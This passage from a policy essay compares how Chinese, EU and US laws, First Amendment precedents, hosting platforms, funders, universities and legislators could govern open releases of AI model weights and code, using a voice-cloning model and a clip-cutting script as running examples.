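China's main binding rules apply to services. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have to control its content and training data. If the service could influence public opinion, they also have to register and undergo a security assessment. The measures don't cover research and development that the public can't use. They therefore apply differently to a Chinese developer that only posts weights than to one that runs a chatbot with the same weights.

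Some proposals would encourage open releases and others would restrict them, but none is law. In 2024, legal scholars published a draft AI law that would free people from liability for open-source code if they clearly explained its functions and risks. Under the three zones proposed by Concordia AI and Z.AI, developers would withhold the most dangerous weights, and DeepSeek wrote a similar idea into its own policy. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a general commitment to better monitoring of AI risks, but it does not require developers to pass any test before publishing weights.

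### What the laws have in common

| | EU, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal review | China, 2023 measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered party | Whoever places the model on the EU market | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Developers who volunteer | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
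| Trigger | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Over 10^26 operations | A frontier model with a link to New York | The developer's choice | A public service |
| Assessment | Tests and assessment of systemic risk | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Much the same | Government review of up to 30 days | Security assessment for influential services |
| Plan | Safeguards, described in the Model Report | Risk framework | Risk framework | Not required | Controls on content and data |
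| Public part | Summary, where necessary | Framework, and a report on each new model | Risk management documents | Not required | Registration details |
| Open weights | Included | Included | Included | Reportedly left out | Left out until somebody offers a service |
| Code alone | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The voice-cloning model would have needed nearly 400 times as much training computing to meet the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model, and nearly 400,000 times as much to meet SB 53's threshold. Even with far more training, it would fall outside these laws because it does only one thing.

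High thresholds exempt thousands of small developers from duties written for companies with legal departments. But they also leave fraud and harassment to laws that punish the person who misuses the model and give developers little reason to consider the risks before publishing.

Most academic releases are exempt too, because few universities can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. The EU's data protection law does cover the speech group's recordings of its volunteers. It requires the group to consider those volunteers, but not people outside the data, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster might call with a cloned voice.

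These laws cover code least of all. The clip-cutting script is not a model, contains no weights and took no computing to train, so none of the thresholds in the table apply to it. A few narrower laws apply to software. Since 2024, for example, Tennessee has made people liable for distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The speech group made its tool for patients who agree to its use, so that law probably wouldn't cover it either.

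### Is published code protected speech?

Any American law that stopped people from publishing code would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

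Courts can uphold some restrictions on code even when it is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. A legislature could make the same argument for restricting the clip-cutting script, which a fraudster can use whether or not anybody reads it.

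Weights fit these precedents less well. Programmers read one another's code, but people learn little from reading billions of numbers, so a court might see weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. Researchers do publish and study weights to share findings, though, and a court might give that some protection.

A rule that only required an assessment would leave developers free to publish, but it could still conflict with the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. California passed a children's privacy law in 2022 that closely resembled the proposed rule. Before launching a new online service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess the risks to them and write a plan with a timeline for reducing those risks. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept the assessment requirement on hold because it was probably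 unconstitutional. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content and then act as censors for the state.

A release form could avoid much of this objection by asking for facts about what a model does, such as whether a programmer could remove the watermark in minutes. Courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require factual statements about a product. A question about whether the model might spread "harmful ideas" would be much harder to defend. Even a factual form carries some legal risk for research published for free, because the more tolerant standard comes from cases about commercial advertising.

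The First Amendment restricts government, so a private website, foundation or university can set conditions that a legislature can't. State universities and federal funders have less freedom, although the government can generally attach conditions to what it pays for.

### Hosting platforms

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub have the most direct power over ordinary releases. They see weights and code of every size at upload, and they can hide or delete a file without having to prove that anyone broke a law.

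Both sites already restrict some uploads. Hugging Face prohibits several kinds of harmful content and lets developers approve each person who requests access to a model. Since 2021, GitHub has expressly allowed security research that attackers could also use, but it reserves the right to restrict code that directly supports an ongoing attack. In 2024, it banned projects that are designed to create disinformation or intimate images without consent, or that promote creating them. These rules mostly concern what a project is for, so they would probably allow the clip-cutting script, which the speech group wrote to prepare a dataset.

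A platform could ask the three code questions and a few questions about misuse at upload, and keep the project private until the developer has answered. But it can't judge most of the answers. The earlier illustrative screen flagged 5.75% of submissions. At that rate, the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads that Erfan and colleagues studied would need about 5,600 plans. Three or four people could read those in a year, at an hour each. Reading plans for all of the site's millions of models would take far more staff. A platform could therefore ask everybody the questions but send plans to a human reader only for subjects such as voice cloning, or once a model starts to become popular.

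If a platform waits until a model is popular before acting, copies can spread beyond its control. In 2022, somebody uploaded a language model trained on an extremist message board to Hugging Face. People had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the site blocked access, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Solid evidence supports the objection that uploaders would simply move to another site. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that July that users had organised to save the models, and that more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face is also a mainstream site, where people could easily find the models, and a shared rule would have kept them off it too. Uploaders who leave the large sites altogether lose most of their audience, so casual misusers often won't find the files, although determined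 criminals still will.

In the EU, platforms can also lose their protection from liability if they ignore a credible report of illegal material, and a listing for one of the newly banned systems is arguably illegal. This would make them respond to complaints faster, but it gives them no reason to ask questions before publication.

### Funders and universities

A funder can require the assessment as a condition of the grant, and experience in biology has shown the advantages of asking for it while the design can still change. The funder can also pay for the work, including the staff time that the speech group needs after its project ends. But a funder has no influence over companies or hobbyists, and it usually stops paying attention to a project after the final report. It could withhold the last payment until the researchers send their assessment and a link to the public repository.

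Some researchers might turn to less demanding funders, but few would give up a large grant to avoid a form that takes an afternoon, and several funders could adopt the same form. Companies that finance university research are more likely to go elsewhere, because they may prefer a laboratory that can publish quickly.

Universities employ their researchers, own some of what they make and can discipline them. A university could also provide the help a small group most lacks, such as a lawyer, a security specialist or someone outside the group to search the repository. Its research ethics board is the obvious body to handle the form, but these boards usually protect the people who take part in a study and may have no one who understands fraud. The university also has a reason to approve an impressive release, because it would bring publicity.

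A student could avoid the rule by posting the files from a personal account, so the university should apply it to all work done with its staff, money or computers. That wouldn't stop a determined student, but most researchers want their university's name on their work.

### Legislators

Only a legislature can compel a developer who doesn't depend on a grant, an employer or a popular website. Legislatures have to set general rules in advance, which is why existing laws rely so much on computing thresholds. For the European ban on sexual material, legislators instead named a specific harm, included systems of any size, and asked whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

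A similar law could require a dated assessment for a short list of subjects, such as tools that imitate a real person's voice. It could cover code by specifying what the software does instead of how much computing it needed. The list would miss new dangers, but an agency with the power to write detailed rules, as in New York, could update it.

Legislators could also use liability. A law could protect developers who honestly explain the risks of open-source code, as the Chinese scholars' draft would. It would be better to treat a careful assessment and a plan that the developer followed as evidence of reasonable care than to grant a complete exemption, since a developer could describe a serious danger accurately and publish anyway. Small groups would then have a reason to assess and manage risks, and the state would not need to read every form.

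Developers can move abroad more easily than they can give up a popular hosting site. The EU addresses relocation by applying its duties to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This works against a company that wants European customers. It is nearly useless against an anonymous person who posts a model file for free from another country, though regulators may be able to reach the site that hosts it.

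An international agreement would leave fewer places where developers could go to avoid the rules. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact on AI since Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. Any such pact is likely to concern the most powerful models, because governments fear those most. Funders and hosting sites will probably enforce rules on a university group with a gaming computer long before an international regulator does.
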